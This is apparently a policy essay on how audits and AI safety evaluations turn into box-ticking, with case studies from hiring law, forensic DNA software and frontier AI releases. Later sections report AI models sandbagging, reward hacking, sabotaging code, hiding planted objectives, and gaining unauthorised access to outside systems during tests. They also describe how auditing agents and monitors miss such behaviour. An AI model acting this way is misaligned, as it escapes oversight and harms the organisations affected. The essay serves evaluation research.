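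Power also argued that organisations reshape themselves to be auditable. They write down what they used to do informally, choose aims they can measure and appoint staff to deal with auditors. The work done for auditors can take over the real work or become decoupled from it. In both cases the auditor can honestly report that the system is in order. Since nobody can easily say what a good audit would have caught, a scandal tends to produce demands for more auditing.

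Critics have mainly objected that Power used the word "audit" too loosely. He treated financial audits, inspections and performance reviews as parts of one trend, and gave little evidence of what particular audits achieve. The objection seems fair. Checking controls is often sensible, because an auditor who confirms that every payment needs two people's approval has learned something about the risk of fraud. Power's argument is therefore more useful for examining a particular audit than for condemning auditing in general.

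### New York's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to commission an independent "bias audit" every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. Under a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool unless someone took action under a different law.

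*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students acting as job seekers looked for the required documents from 391 employers in the law's first months and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Two employers could use the same software but give its scores different weight, so that only one of them would need an audit. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have had an audit done and kept the results private. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell how many employers are breaking the law.

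The employers' discretion also makes the published results hard to interpret. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Perhaps most of the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or perhaps employers with low ratios didn't publish them. They had a reason not to, since a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost far more than the maximum fine, which Wright and colleagues put at $547,500 a year.

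Gerchick and colleagues then gathered all the bias audits they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116. One of the main problems was missing data on applicants' race and sex. Suppose 1,000 people apply and only 400 state their sex. Among those 400, the tool advances 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. If the other 600 are also half men and half women, and the tool advances 150 of those men and 90 of those women, the ratio for all applicants is 0.72. An auditor who used only the first group would correctly calculate 0.9 and miss the larger disparity. Gerchick and colleagues found that the ratios for many of the real tools could fall below 0.8 after accounting for missing data.

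DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises an audit of the city agency that enforces the law, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025. The agency had reviewed 32 published bias audits and identified one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The agency had a formal workbook for such reviews but hadn't used it. It also relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of them never reached the agency.

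The Comptroller's staff learned this by repeating the agency's work. The agency had a workbook and a hotline, so confirming only that they existed would not have revealed it. The agency agreed to most of the staff's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money and staff, and a commissioner whom WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes as enforcement-oriented. These changes don't establish that its reviews of bias audits have improved.

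### A forensic standard that asks laboratories to "consider" errors

Employers could avoid Local Law 144 by deciding that it didn't apply to them. Forensic laboratories couldn't as easily exempt their DNA software from testing, but they could test it without drawing the most important conclusion.

Probabilistic genotyping software helps laboratories interpret DNA from crime scenes, especially mixtures from several people. It produces a likelihood ratio that compares the hypothesis that a suspect contributed to the DNA with the hypothesis that someone else did. A laboratory has to test the software before using it on real cases, partly to establish which kinds of sample the software can handle. In 2020 a standards body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences published ASB 018, a standard for such tests.

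*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five test reports from four American laboratories. All five complied with ASB 018 on a permissive reading, but no laboratory used the errors it found to rule out any kind of sample.

New York's laboratory reported in 2021 that analysts had underestimated the number of contributors in 25 of 40 five-person mixtures, and that several of the software's false negatives came from such mixtures. It didn't limit the software's use on them. For some other errors, it wrote that a "trained analyst" would notice and correct the odd output, but it hadn't tested whether analysts do. Two laboratories gave the software the true number of contributors, which nobody knows in a real case. Maryland's, one of the two, hadn't specified what results it expected, but it concluded that the software had performed "as expected" after finding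 false negative rates of up to 16%.

ASB 018 requires a laboratory to "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of miscounting contributors, but it doesn't require the laboratory to decide in advance how accurate the software should be or to state any limits afterwards. A laboratory can also measure accuracy in one experiment, vary the analyst's inputs in another, and still comply without finding out how much analysts' mistakes reduce accuracy.

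These omissions can affect trials. In two federal cases, judges excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range that the laboratory's own tests supported. In another, the judge treated compliance with published standards, including those of the standards body, as a reason to admit the evidence. A laboratory that complies without setting any limits can use its compliance to argue for admission, while the defendant has no stated range to use in challenging the results.

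Jin and colleagues' findings are better evidence of what ASB 018 permits than of what it has caused. Only one of the five reports claimed to follow the standard, and three predate it. The software's developers say that 91 American laboratories use it, so the five reports may not be typical. Two of the researchers regularly testify in cases involving such software, which gives them unusual knowledge of it but perhaps also a fixed opinion of it.

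### Duties on frontier developers

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind Senate Bill 53, the California law that requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and it gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. The disclosures are meant partly for the officials and legislators who will write later rules, because one aim of the law is to produce evidence about risks that are still poorly understood.

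A developer could meet much of this duty by rote. It writes the framework it has to follow, and a vague framework is easier to comply with than a precise one. If xAI had promised only to avoid releasing models that lie "excessively", nobody could have shown that Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit. Ziosi notes that one choice California faces in implementing the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

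The European Commission has more direct powers. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) reports that, in practice, enforcement runs through a voluntary Code of Practice, and that providers who sign it are presumed to comply with the law. The Code identifies the stages at which they must disclose information but largely leaves them to decide what is relevant. Martino Lena argues that a provider can therefore meet the requirements while disclosing little.

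One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count GPT-6 Astra's refusals as correct answers. She considers it defensible, but points out that nothing in the system card marks it as a choice about which error to risk rather than a technical detail. She wants the AI Office to list the points at which developers make such judgements and have developers explain each judgement. Developers could presumably write these explanations by rote too. That would be harder with an evaluation that the AI Office designs and runs itself, because developers wouldn't write the questions or the report.

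In the newest commitments, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the companies signed with the White House in September.

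Each company can prove it has hired an auditor by producing a contract, and it may do so before anyone has settled the minimum standards. The deadlines don't determine what the auditors must examine, what they must write or who will read it. Internal controls are also what Power thought auditors would end up checking. If the auditors only confirm that a safety team exists and that someone is responsible for each control, all six companies could pass without anyone learning whether their evaluations would catch a dangerous model. Standards that required auditors to examine the evaluations would make that much less likely.

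A lot will depend on who the auditors are. Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) studied the audit rules in EU and British laws on online platforms in *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. They warn that traditional audit firms may force new kinds of work into standard methods, and that subcontracting and tight timelines may weaken the work further. This is a prediction, based largely on the laws and on what the firms advertised and told regulators, but it fits the market described in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The Big Four accounting firms know how to review compliance but have little expertise in frontier AI, while evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research have that expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. The paper suggests that developers could hire one of each.

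### Ways to judge compliance

A reviewer also needs a way to decide whether a developer has followed its framework. Homewood and colleagues compare three methods. The table shows how each would apply to an invented commitment to "elicit each model's full capabilities before release".

| Method | What the reviewer does | How a developer could pass by rote |
|---|---|---|
| Grade each commitment | Judges whether the developer kept it, on a pass/fail scale or by degrees | The reviewer accepts any reasonable-looking effort as elicitation |
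| List of controls | Checks a sample of specific measures, such as a minimum number of attempts at each task | Staff make every attempt and nobody thinks about the results |
| Maturity scale | Places the process on a scale of five levels and compares it with a target | Staff document a weak process well and repeat it consistently |

Grading the commitments directly takes little work, and outsiders can easily match each grade to a commitment. But if a commitment is vague, two reviewers could disagree in good faith about whether the company had kept it.

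Controls remove much of that uncertainty. For example, to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, a developer might assign two people to monitor it, review the threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. A reviewer can check whether each of these was done, but she won't learn from that whether the monitors noticed anything or whether the meeting changed the safety case. This method works well for evaluation steps that are useful even when done by rote, and much less well for steps that depend on people's judgment.

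A maturity scale can better reflect whether a process informs decisions. In one of Homewood and colleagues' examples, a developer has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 3, which is often the target, staff forecast consistently and managers fully integrate the forecasts into their decisions. The developer doesn't have to describe how it tracks the forecasts' accuracy until level 4, and the reviewer can't recalculate the accuracy scores until level 5. A developer could therefore reach level 3 with forecasts that inform its decisions but are often wrong.

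None of these methods tests whether the framework is any good, which Homewood and colleagues leave to a separate "adequacy" review. They warn that an inaccurate compliance review could create a false sense of security. A developer might still prefer the compliance review, since a test of its own rules is easier to pass.

They also describe a "minimalist" review, in which an accounting firm reads high-level material, such as organisation charts and board minutes, and grades the commitments as they stand. The company then announces that a review took place but delays nothing because of the findings. Even this could reveal that nobody was responsible for a threshold, and it might be a reasonable first step for a company that has never been reviewed, but it would tell outsiders almost nothing. A more thorough reviewer would also interview staff, follow a process from start to finish and test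 the models. The company could agree in advance to delay a release if the reviewer found a failure in a key area.

### What model reports leave out

Reporting standards set out what readers need to know to judge a test for themselves. STREAM, a 2025 standard, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological risk. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compares the reports for o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. Seven of the 23 criteria went unmet in all three reports. No developer gave a sample question with its answer, a full account of how it elicited the model's capabilities, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusion.

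Such details can change what a score appears to show. OpenAI reported that o3 and its older model o1 both scored 59% on a virology test. It had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio later tested both models on its recommended version, in which a model has to identify every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. The apparent lack of progress may therefore have come from the easier format. When the researchers added the human scores missing from Google's report, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of human experts on three of six tests and might have been level with them on the others. (On the virology test, the humans had taken the harder version.)

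All three reports were published before STREAM, so the developers weren't ignoring it. The researchers have the impression that reports have become more detailed.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that also covers the circumstances of a test, such as who ran it, who paid and what access the testers had. The paper examines 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. Only seven specified the testers' access or resources, and only three gave any details of the testers' contracts, their conflicts of interest or how the developer had selected them. Even those three mostly described the people who provided human scores for comparison.

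None of the 20 reports specified when its results would expire, for instance after a certain amount of further training. If Anthropic had set such a condition for LAB-Bench, its staff might have remembered to repeat the saturation warning in the card for Claude Opus 4.

The gaps in the reports partly reflect gaps in the rules. Of the 21 laws, guidelines and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, only two required or recommended that reports disclose the testers' access. One was the EU AI Act, which they read together with a draft of its Code of Practice. The Act was also the only one of the six sets of government regulations to address all nine items in their template. Developers may therefore find it harder to satisfy European rules with a thin report, but they still decide how much detail is enough.

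Better reports would also have to be read to inform decisions. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, whose answers suggested that evaluators use these reports more than policymakers do, because policymakers are short of time and technical knowledge.

Developers could follow either template by rote. Staufer and colleagues scored how fully a report described the testing, regardless of how good the testing was, so a report that openly justified having no outside review would get full marks for that item. STREAM's question about which results would have changed the conclusion is probably the hardest item to answer without giving useful information. If a developer answers it precisely, readers can check that answer against the results for its next model.

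### Records that other people can use

Other people may learn a lot from a published report even if whoever filled it in learned nothing. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential problems because employers had posted their bias audits. Jin and colleagues could work out how little ASB 018 requires because laboratories had put their reports in a public repository. Stein-Perlman noticed the missing warning about LAB-Bench by comparing two system cards.

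Other people can also hold an organisation to what it has published. The judges who excluded DNA results relied on ranges that the laboratories had established in their own tests. Under Senate Bill 53, a developer that departs from its published framework breaks the law, so even an unenthusiastic developer has a reason to find out what its framework requires, at least if it expects officials to check.

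But these benefits depend on people being able to find the records and willing to do the work of studying them. New York City has no public collection of bias audits, and some employers or auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last one, which erased the old version. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding the audits and extracting their data. The results of such work also often arrive after the harm. An applicant whom a biased tool rejected in 2023 gained nothing from a study published in 2025, and a reader who discovers a flaw in a system card usually does so after the model's release.

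As outsiders use published records more successfully, companies have more reason to publish less. New York's employers may have reacted this way, but nobody could tell whether they did, because the law let them decide whether it applied to them.

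## How to detect a procedure that no longer informs decisions

A procedure that informs decisions and one that no longer does can leave identical records, so telling them apart takes other evidence. Rae and Alexander described probative blindness partly so that people could look for it in current safety work, before an accident exposes it. At least five methods could detect it in AI evaluations, though staff can learn to carry out each method by rote, just as they can the evaluations themselves.

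### Trace past decisions back to results

A decision trace probably takes the least effort of the five methods. An investigator lists a developer's recent releases, the main test results for each and what the company did. For each result, she asks what the company would have done if the result had been different. If no possible result of a test would have changed any of the company's decisions, the test had no value for those decisions, though it may have been useful for something else.

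Public accounts are detailed enough for a rough trace of some results from 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Result to reverse | Would the decision have changed? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It did worse than its predecessor on two tests of how it reported its actions and whether it stayed within its authorised scope | Probably, because OpenAI cited these problems when it dropped the launch |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | An early version refused only 2.1% of requests to get dangerous DNA past screening | Probably, because an updated version refused them all before release |
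| GPT-6 Astra | It scored below OpenAI's warning mark on a test of laboratory know-how | Probably not, because OpenAI treated the model as High in biology anyway |
| Claude Opus 4 | It fell short of humans on one part of LAB-Bench | Probably not, because Anthropic applied the stricter protections anyway |

Reversing one result at a time can make a useful test look useless. If either of the two bad results for GPT-6.1 Astra was enough to stop the launch, reversing one would have changed nothing, even though both tests were working. The investigator should therefore also reverse results in groups. She also has to consider results that never occurred. Otherwise, she would have written off SecureBio's DNA-screening test during the period when every model refused every request.

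The method's main weakness is that it relies on people's memories. Almost anyone who signed off on a release will say that a worse result would have stopped it. Their answers are more credible if documents from the time support them, such as a launch plan that left room for a delay.

A company could also turn the trace into a routine by adding a box to its release form for "results that informed this decision", where staff would soon list every test. The check would be harder to reduce to a routine if the company instead stated in advance what would change its mind and outsiders watched whether it did. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from its model Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on observations that could change its assessment.

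### Write down predictions before the test

Before a test, people who know the model can write down the score they expect and how sure they are. Someone else keeps the predictions until the results are in. Over time, this record shows how often the results surprise anyone and whether the surprises lead to action. It also prevents people from deciding afterwards that they expected whatever happened. The Maryland DNA laboratory could do this because it had never specified what it expected.

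Suppose that before each test, staff give a range that they think has an 80% chance of containing the score. If they are well calibrated, about one score in five should fall outside its range, and the chance of twenty in a row falling inside is only about 1% (0.8^20). A run like that suggests that the ranges are too wide. But if the ranges are narrow and still contain nearly every score, staff can apparently predict the scores without running the test.

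A lack of surprising results wouldn't alone justify dropping a test, since a working test can go for years without surprising anyone. Surprises aren't always a good sign either, because very noisy scores are surprising but uninformative. A record of surprises is most informative when staff also write down what they would do about a surprising result.

Predicting scores before an evaluation becomes less informative when staff copy the last model's score and add a few points, or when they write the prediction after a preliminary run. Dating each entry helps with the second problem. A manager could address the first by asking for a sentence of reasoning, though staff can copy that from the last entry too.

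### Ask people what the test rules out

In an explain-back interview, the engineer who runs a test and the executive who signs off on it explain it separately, without notes. The interviewer asks each of them what a good result rules out, what result would be worrying, and how a dangerous model might pass anyway, then compares their answers with each other and with the design of the test. An executive who doesn't understand a virology test might say that biology is "covered", while one who does might say that the model couldn't answer these questions with the tools it had, and that this is weak evidence about a model with better tools.

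Outsiders can't hold these interviews, but they can look for the same understanding in published reports. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated audit of four kinds of misbehaviour, including resisting shutdown and tampering with evaluations. An AI auditor ran repeated tests in 16 scenarios, and the model was graded from 1 to 10 on how fully it misbehaved. The report explains that these grades don't establish that the model could carry out such an action against live controls, or would do so in real use. To do so in real use, the model would also need to be able to beat real controls, have the same opportunity, and tend to misbehave even outside scenarios it might recognise as artificial.

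Whoever wrote that passage could probably pass an explain-back interview, but it is less clear that the people who approved the model could. A careful passage can also stay in report after report when everyone has stopped thinking about it, as the pass mark for LAB-Bench did in Anthropic's system cards.

An interviewer can underrate people who have good judgement but explain it poorly, and overrate people who explain a danger fluently but release the model regardless. If a test result automatically decides whether a model is released, the executive's ignorance may not matter, so the interviewer should talk to whoever set the threshold. Once people know the questions, they will rehearse the answers. The interviewer could instead give them an invented set of results with a flaw in it and ask whether they would approve the release.

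### Compare the record with what happened

Researchers who studied surgical checklists had to watch operations in person to find out which steps teams skipped. AI evaluations are easier to observe in one respect, because computers keep transcripts of what the model did. An investigator can read these months later, so her presence can't affect how anyone behaved during the evaluation. She would still have to observe the staff in person to see whether they read the transcripts.

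Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anyone who checked only the instructions would have concluded that the tests were isolated.

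Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. To save time, it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some. Staff found these in August while collecting material for METR, and identified a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

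Finding known cases again is a sensible check on a search, but there were only four, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the search. All four also came from evaluations built by the same partner, so the search may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

People can't read hundreds of millions of transcripts, so this method increasingly depends on AI readers. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested several on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best ones caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task) and about 80% of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

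Even at those rates, people can be left with far too much to check. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 transcripts with 100 cases of sandbagging, the AI reader would catch 80 of them and also flag about 4,995 transcripts without sandbagging. A person would have to read about 63 flagged transcripts for each real case. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI readers are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet for catching almost every instance.

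AI systems that read transcripts can be biased as well as inaccurate. METR used such readers to investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and warned that the readers often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. In October 2026 METR also warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of misbehaviour, in which case the transcripts may be unreliable. A more ordinary danger is that staff attach an AI-written summary to each evaluation and stop opening the transcripts.

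### Plant known defects

Suppose forty models in a row pass the good safety test from the earlier worked example, which catches 70% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If one model in ten is dangerous, each has an 88.5% chance of passing. The chance that all forty pass is then 0.885^40, or about 0.8%, so something has probably changed.

Forty straight passes can't show whether the models became safer or the test stopped detecting danger. If the test fails one safe model in twenty and the developer no longer makes dangerous models, the chance of forty straight passes is 0.95^40, or about 13%. If the test now fails one model in twenty regardless of danger, the chance is the same. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore exactly 1, and a longer run of passes would not distinguish them.

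Counting how often the test gives the right answer is also misleading. In *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) describes experts who rely so heavily on a rule such as "it's just the wind" that an object with the rule written on it could replace them. A rubber stamp reading "safe" would never catch a dangerous model, but in the worked example it would be right about 90% of models, compared with about 92.5% for the good test. If only one model in twenty were dangerous, the stamp would be right 95% of the time and the test slightly under 94%.

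A planted-defect test feeds the procedure a case that someone already knows is bad. Inspectors do this when they try to carry dummy weapons through airport security, and medical laboratories receive samples whose correct results the test organiser already knows. Ideally the staff can't tell which case is planted. If they can, the test will probably measure only their best work.

A few planted cases can expose a very bad test. A test that catches 30% of such cases would miss ten in a row only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). After ten misses, the 95% upper limit on the true detection rate is about 26%, the rate at which ten straight misses would have a 5% chance.

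Showing that a test is good takes more cases. A procedure that catches three out of three planted cases might still have a true detection rate of only 37%, by the same standard. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show that the rate is above 90%. These figures assume that the planted cases resemble the real dangers, and nobody can confirm that for a danger they haven't thought of.

The organiser also has to include harmless cases, because a procedure that flags everything will catch every planted defect. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, had a similar problem when they trained an AI auditor on models with planted behaviours. With their first scoring methods, the auditor learned to invent alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. They had to change the scoring, and they needed to include harmless models to keep false alarms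 rare. A human team paid a bonus for every planted defect it found might respond similarly.

### Auditing exercises on deliberately flawed models

AI researchers have run planted-defect tests called auditing games. One group trains a model to have a hidden fault, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

| Exercise | What the researchers planted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective, 2025 | One model that exploited flaws in the system used to score its answers | 3 of 4 human teams found the objective |
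| Automated search, 2025 | Ten unwanted behaviours | An AI agent found 7 |
| Hidden ability, 2025 | Two models that underperformed on purpose, alongside three harmless ones | A human team classified 1 of 5 correctly, and later 2 of 5 |
| Open sabotage, 2026 | Three models that sabotaged Anthropic's work, alongside two harmless ones | A researcher working with an AI agent classified all 5 correctly |
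| Benchmark of hidden behaviours, 2026 | 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours | An AI agent succeeded in 22% to 51% of attempts on average, depending on how the researchers had trained the model |
| Delayed sabotage, 2026 | One model that put bugs in code only after repeated use of the same memory file | Anthropic's audit missed it |

The hidden-objective game comes from Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, who also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and that the team without it failed. An outside evaluator who can only send questions to a model is in much the same position as that team.

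People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that researchers at Anthropic therefore built to play it repeatedly. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%, although the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents. A different agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it produced.

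Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the game harder by including harmless models with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to give a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to any harmless model. After 160 person-hours, they had missed one of the two sandbaggers and accused all three harmless models. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, they found the sandbagger they had missed but still got three of the five models wrong, compared with an average of 2.5 wrong from flipping a coin for each model. The researchers warn that they tested too few models, with only one team of auditors, to estimate a detection rate.

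*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), is closer to a test of a real release procedure. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work but not to hide it. An AI agent then tested these and two harmless versions with the same settings as in a real audit. A researcher who judges the results of real audits had two hours to judge these. He put the chance of sabotage at more than 97% for the saboteurs and less than 50% for each harmless version. He wrote that he would try hard to block a broad release of the saboteurs.

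The AI agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs in its overall reports. The transcripts for the other two contained clear sabotage and statements of intent, but the agent lost this evidence when it summarised and averaged thousands of conversations. A manager who read only the reports would have cleared both models. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have succeeded without help if the harmless models had been as well behaved as the Claude models on sale. That is plausible, but better-behaved harmless models would make the task easier.

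The researcher also knew the audit was a game, so he had more reason to be suspicious than someone auditing the latest in a series of well-behaved models. To find out how he performs in routine audits, Anthropic would have to include a sabotaging model among them without telling him.

The result of an audit test can depend more on which fault was planted than on the auditor's skill. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to show behaviours such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator succeeded if one of its ten guesses was right. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. On models that had learned from example conversations and received the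 stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chatting by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A developer that planted only the easier kind of fault could therefore truthfully report a detection rate of 87%. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing on models with only one kind of planted fault could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder kinds. They don't know which kind of model most resembles one that became dangerous without anyone intending it.

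By April 2026, Anthropic had tested its real auditing methods in four exercises. The audits caught the planted models in the first three but missed the one in the fourth, which was the model with the memory file. Anthropic considered this consistent with its existing view that audits may overlook behaviour that rarely or never occurs in the situations they cover. Its separate monitoring of models in use did detect the sabotage, and the way its staff were then using Claude would not have triggered it.

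This reading is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had published a prediction that the audit would fail. It is also unclear whether catching the model would have changed the overall risk rating of "very low, but higher than for previous models". If not, the exercise had no effect on that rating, though it did show readers some of the audit's limits. According to its table of contents, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still uses the alignment assessment to argue that severe and pervasive misalignment is unlikely. The report separately addresses a different problem, a model that misbehaves only under rare conditions.

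Planted cases can test monitoring as well. Anthropic put five transcripts from an internal exercise into a day of real traffic, and the final stage of its monitoring brought four of them to a researcher's attention. This test could become routine too if staff used the same five transcripts every time, because they could tune the monitoring to catch those five without learning whether it catches anything else.

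### What outsiders can do

Outsiders can carry out a partial decision trace using only public documents. The Belfer Center study of responses to evaluators' findings is a large-scale example. Outsiders can also write down what they expect from the next system card before it appears, then count how many of its results surprise them.

Outsiders can't plant a flawed model in a developer's release process, but they can look up how well its tools have done on planted models elsewhere. The Beam audit, for example, used a version of an auditing tool called Petri. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their AI investigator succeeded in 30.9% of attempts with summaries from Petri, compared with 35.5% with ordinary chatting. However, they used Petri's default scenarios, which don't cover many of the behaviours they had planted, whereas Beam's developer chose scenarios for the behaviours it was worried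 about. The comparison therefore doesn't justify dismissing the developer's results, but it is a reason to ask how often its own version catches a planted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could check this too.

The other methods need the developer's cooperation. METR staff spent three weeks trying to get past the internal monitoring at Anthropic and, with someone from Redwood Research, at OpenAI. They found new weaknesses both times.

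Two outside reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report were based on different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic also shared extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In a decision trace, the next question is what Anthropic would have done differently if it had declared the threshold crossed.

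No frontier developer appears to have said publicly that it applies all five methods to its release procedures. Anthropic may come closest, since it has published planted-defect tests, an auditor's recorded probabilities and a comparison of transcripts with the model's instructions. Developers may do more in private. Explain-back interviews in particular would leave little public evidence, and a company would have little reason to announce that its executives did badly in them.

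## How to design evaluations that keep their purpose

When a check no longer informs decisions, the right remedy depends on how it failed. The developer will be tempted to add another check, but that may only create a second one that doesn't inform decisions.

| How the check failed | Design measure | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| No result would have changed the decision | Attach an action to each possible result before the test | The action may not suit the case |
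| People read too much into a score | State and justify the test's assumptions | Many assumptions can't yet be justified |
| Models outgrew the test | Give it an expiry condition and a named owner | Staff have to repeat or replace tests more often |
| Staff ticked the box without thinking | Shorten the list and add a question that needs an open answer | Someone has to read the answers |
| The launch went ahead regardless | Let someone outside the release schedule stop it | Some delays will be needless |

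No one seems to have trialled any of these measures on AI release decisions, so the case for them rests on evidence from other fields and on what has gone wrong without them.

### Actions fixed before the test

OpenAI wrote that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at hacking challenges, but it had not said what score would be sufficient. Scientists guard against this with pre-registration, recording their plan before they have any results. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions affect safety scores, pre-registration is "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation".

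Setting an evaluation's rules in advance is at least feasible. For *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026), the researchers locked their test specification before they generated any data. They computed a hash of the file, a code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and software checked it at every later change. To correct a flaw, they had to issue a new version, flag the difference and leave the old version in place. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers registered their protocol after a pilot on 14 models, then applied it to six models that came out later. A developer could likewise set its rules before the model exists. But neither team had a product that depended on the result, so their work can't show whether a developer would stick to its rules.

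The evaluation plan also has to include the action that will follow from the results. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary developer that won't release an assistant if its estimated risk exceeds a set limit. After release, testers keep looking for ways past the safeguards. If the estimate climbs towards the limit, the developer has to repair the safeguards or restrict access before the risk reaches the limit. Repairs might take a month, so the developer has to estimate the risk a month ahead. The month is arbitrary, but the reasoning applies to any planned response that takes time.

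An action chosen in advance may be wrong for the case. Planning a range of actions helps, and it gives staff less reason to explain away a bad result. A middling score might lead to a retest or a release to vetted users, and only the worst results would lead to a halt.

### Assumptions behind a score

To stop people reading too much into scores, Barnett and Thiergart proposed in *Declare and Justify* that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and have outside experts review the justifications. Regulators would halt development if the evaluations revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

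Barnett and Thiergart think some assumptions could be justified when the danger is a person misusing the model. For instance, if evaluators can test a version without safety training while the public gets only monitored access, the evaluators are likely to get more out of the model than an attacker would. They don't see how to justify the same assumptions when the danger is a model acting on its own, because it might find a route to harm that no human would think of, or underperform on purpose. Forecasts about future models also depend on warning signs appearing well before the danger does, and nobody can yet show that they will.

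Taken literally, the proposal could halt much of frontier AI development today. Its proponents may accept that, but a government that doesn't would be tempted to approve weak justifications, which would make the review a formality. A more modest use of the idea is to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it.

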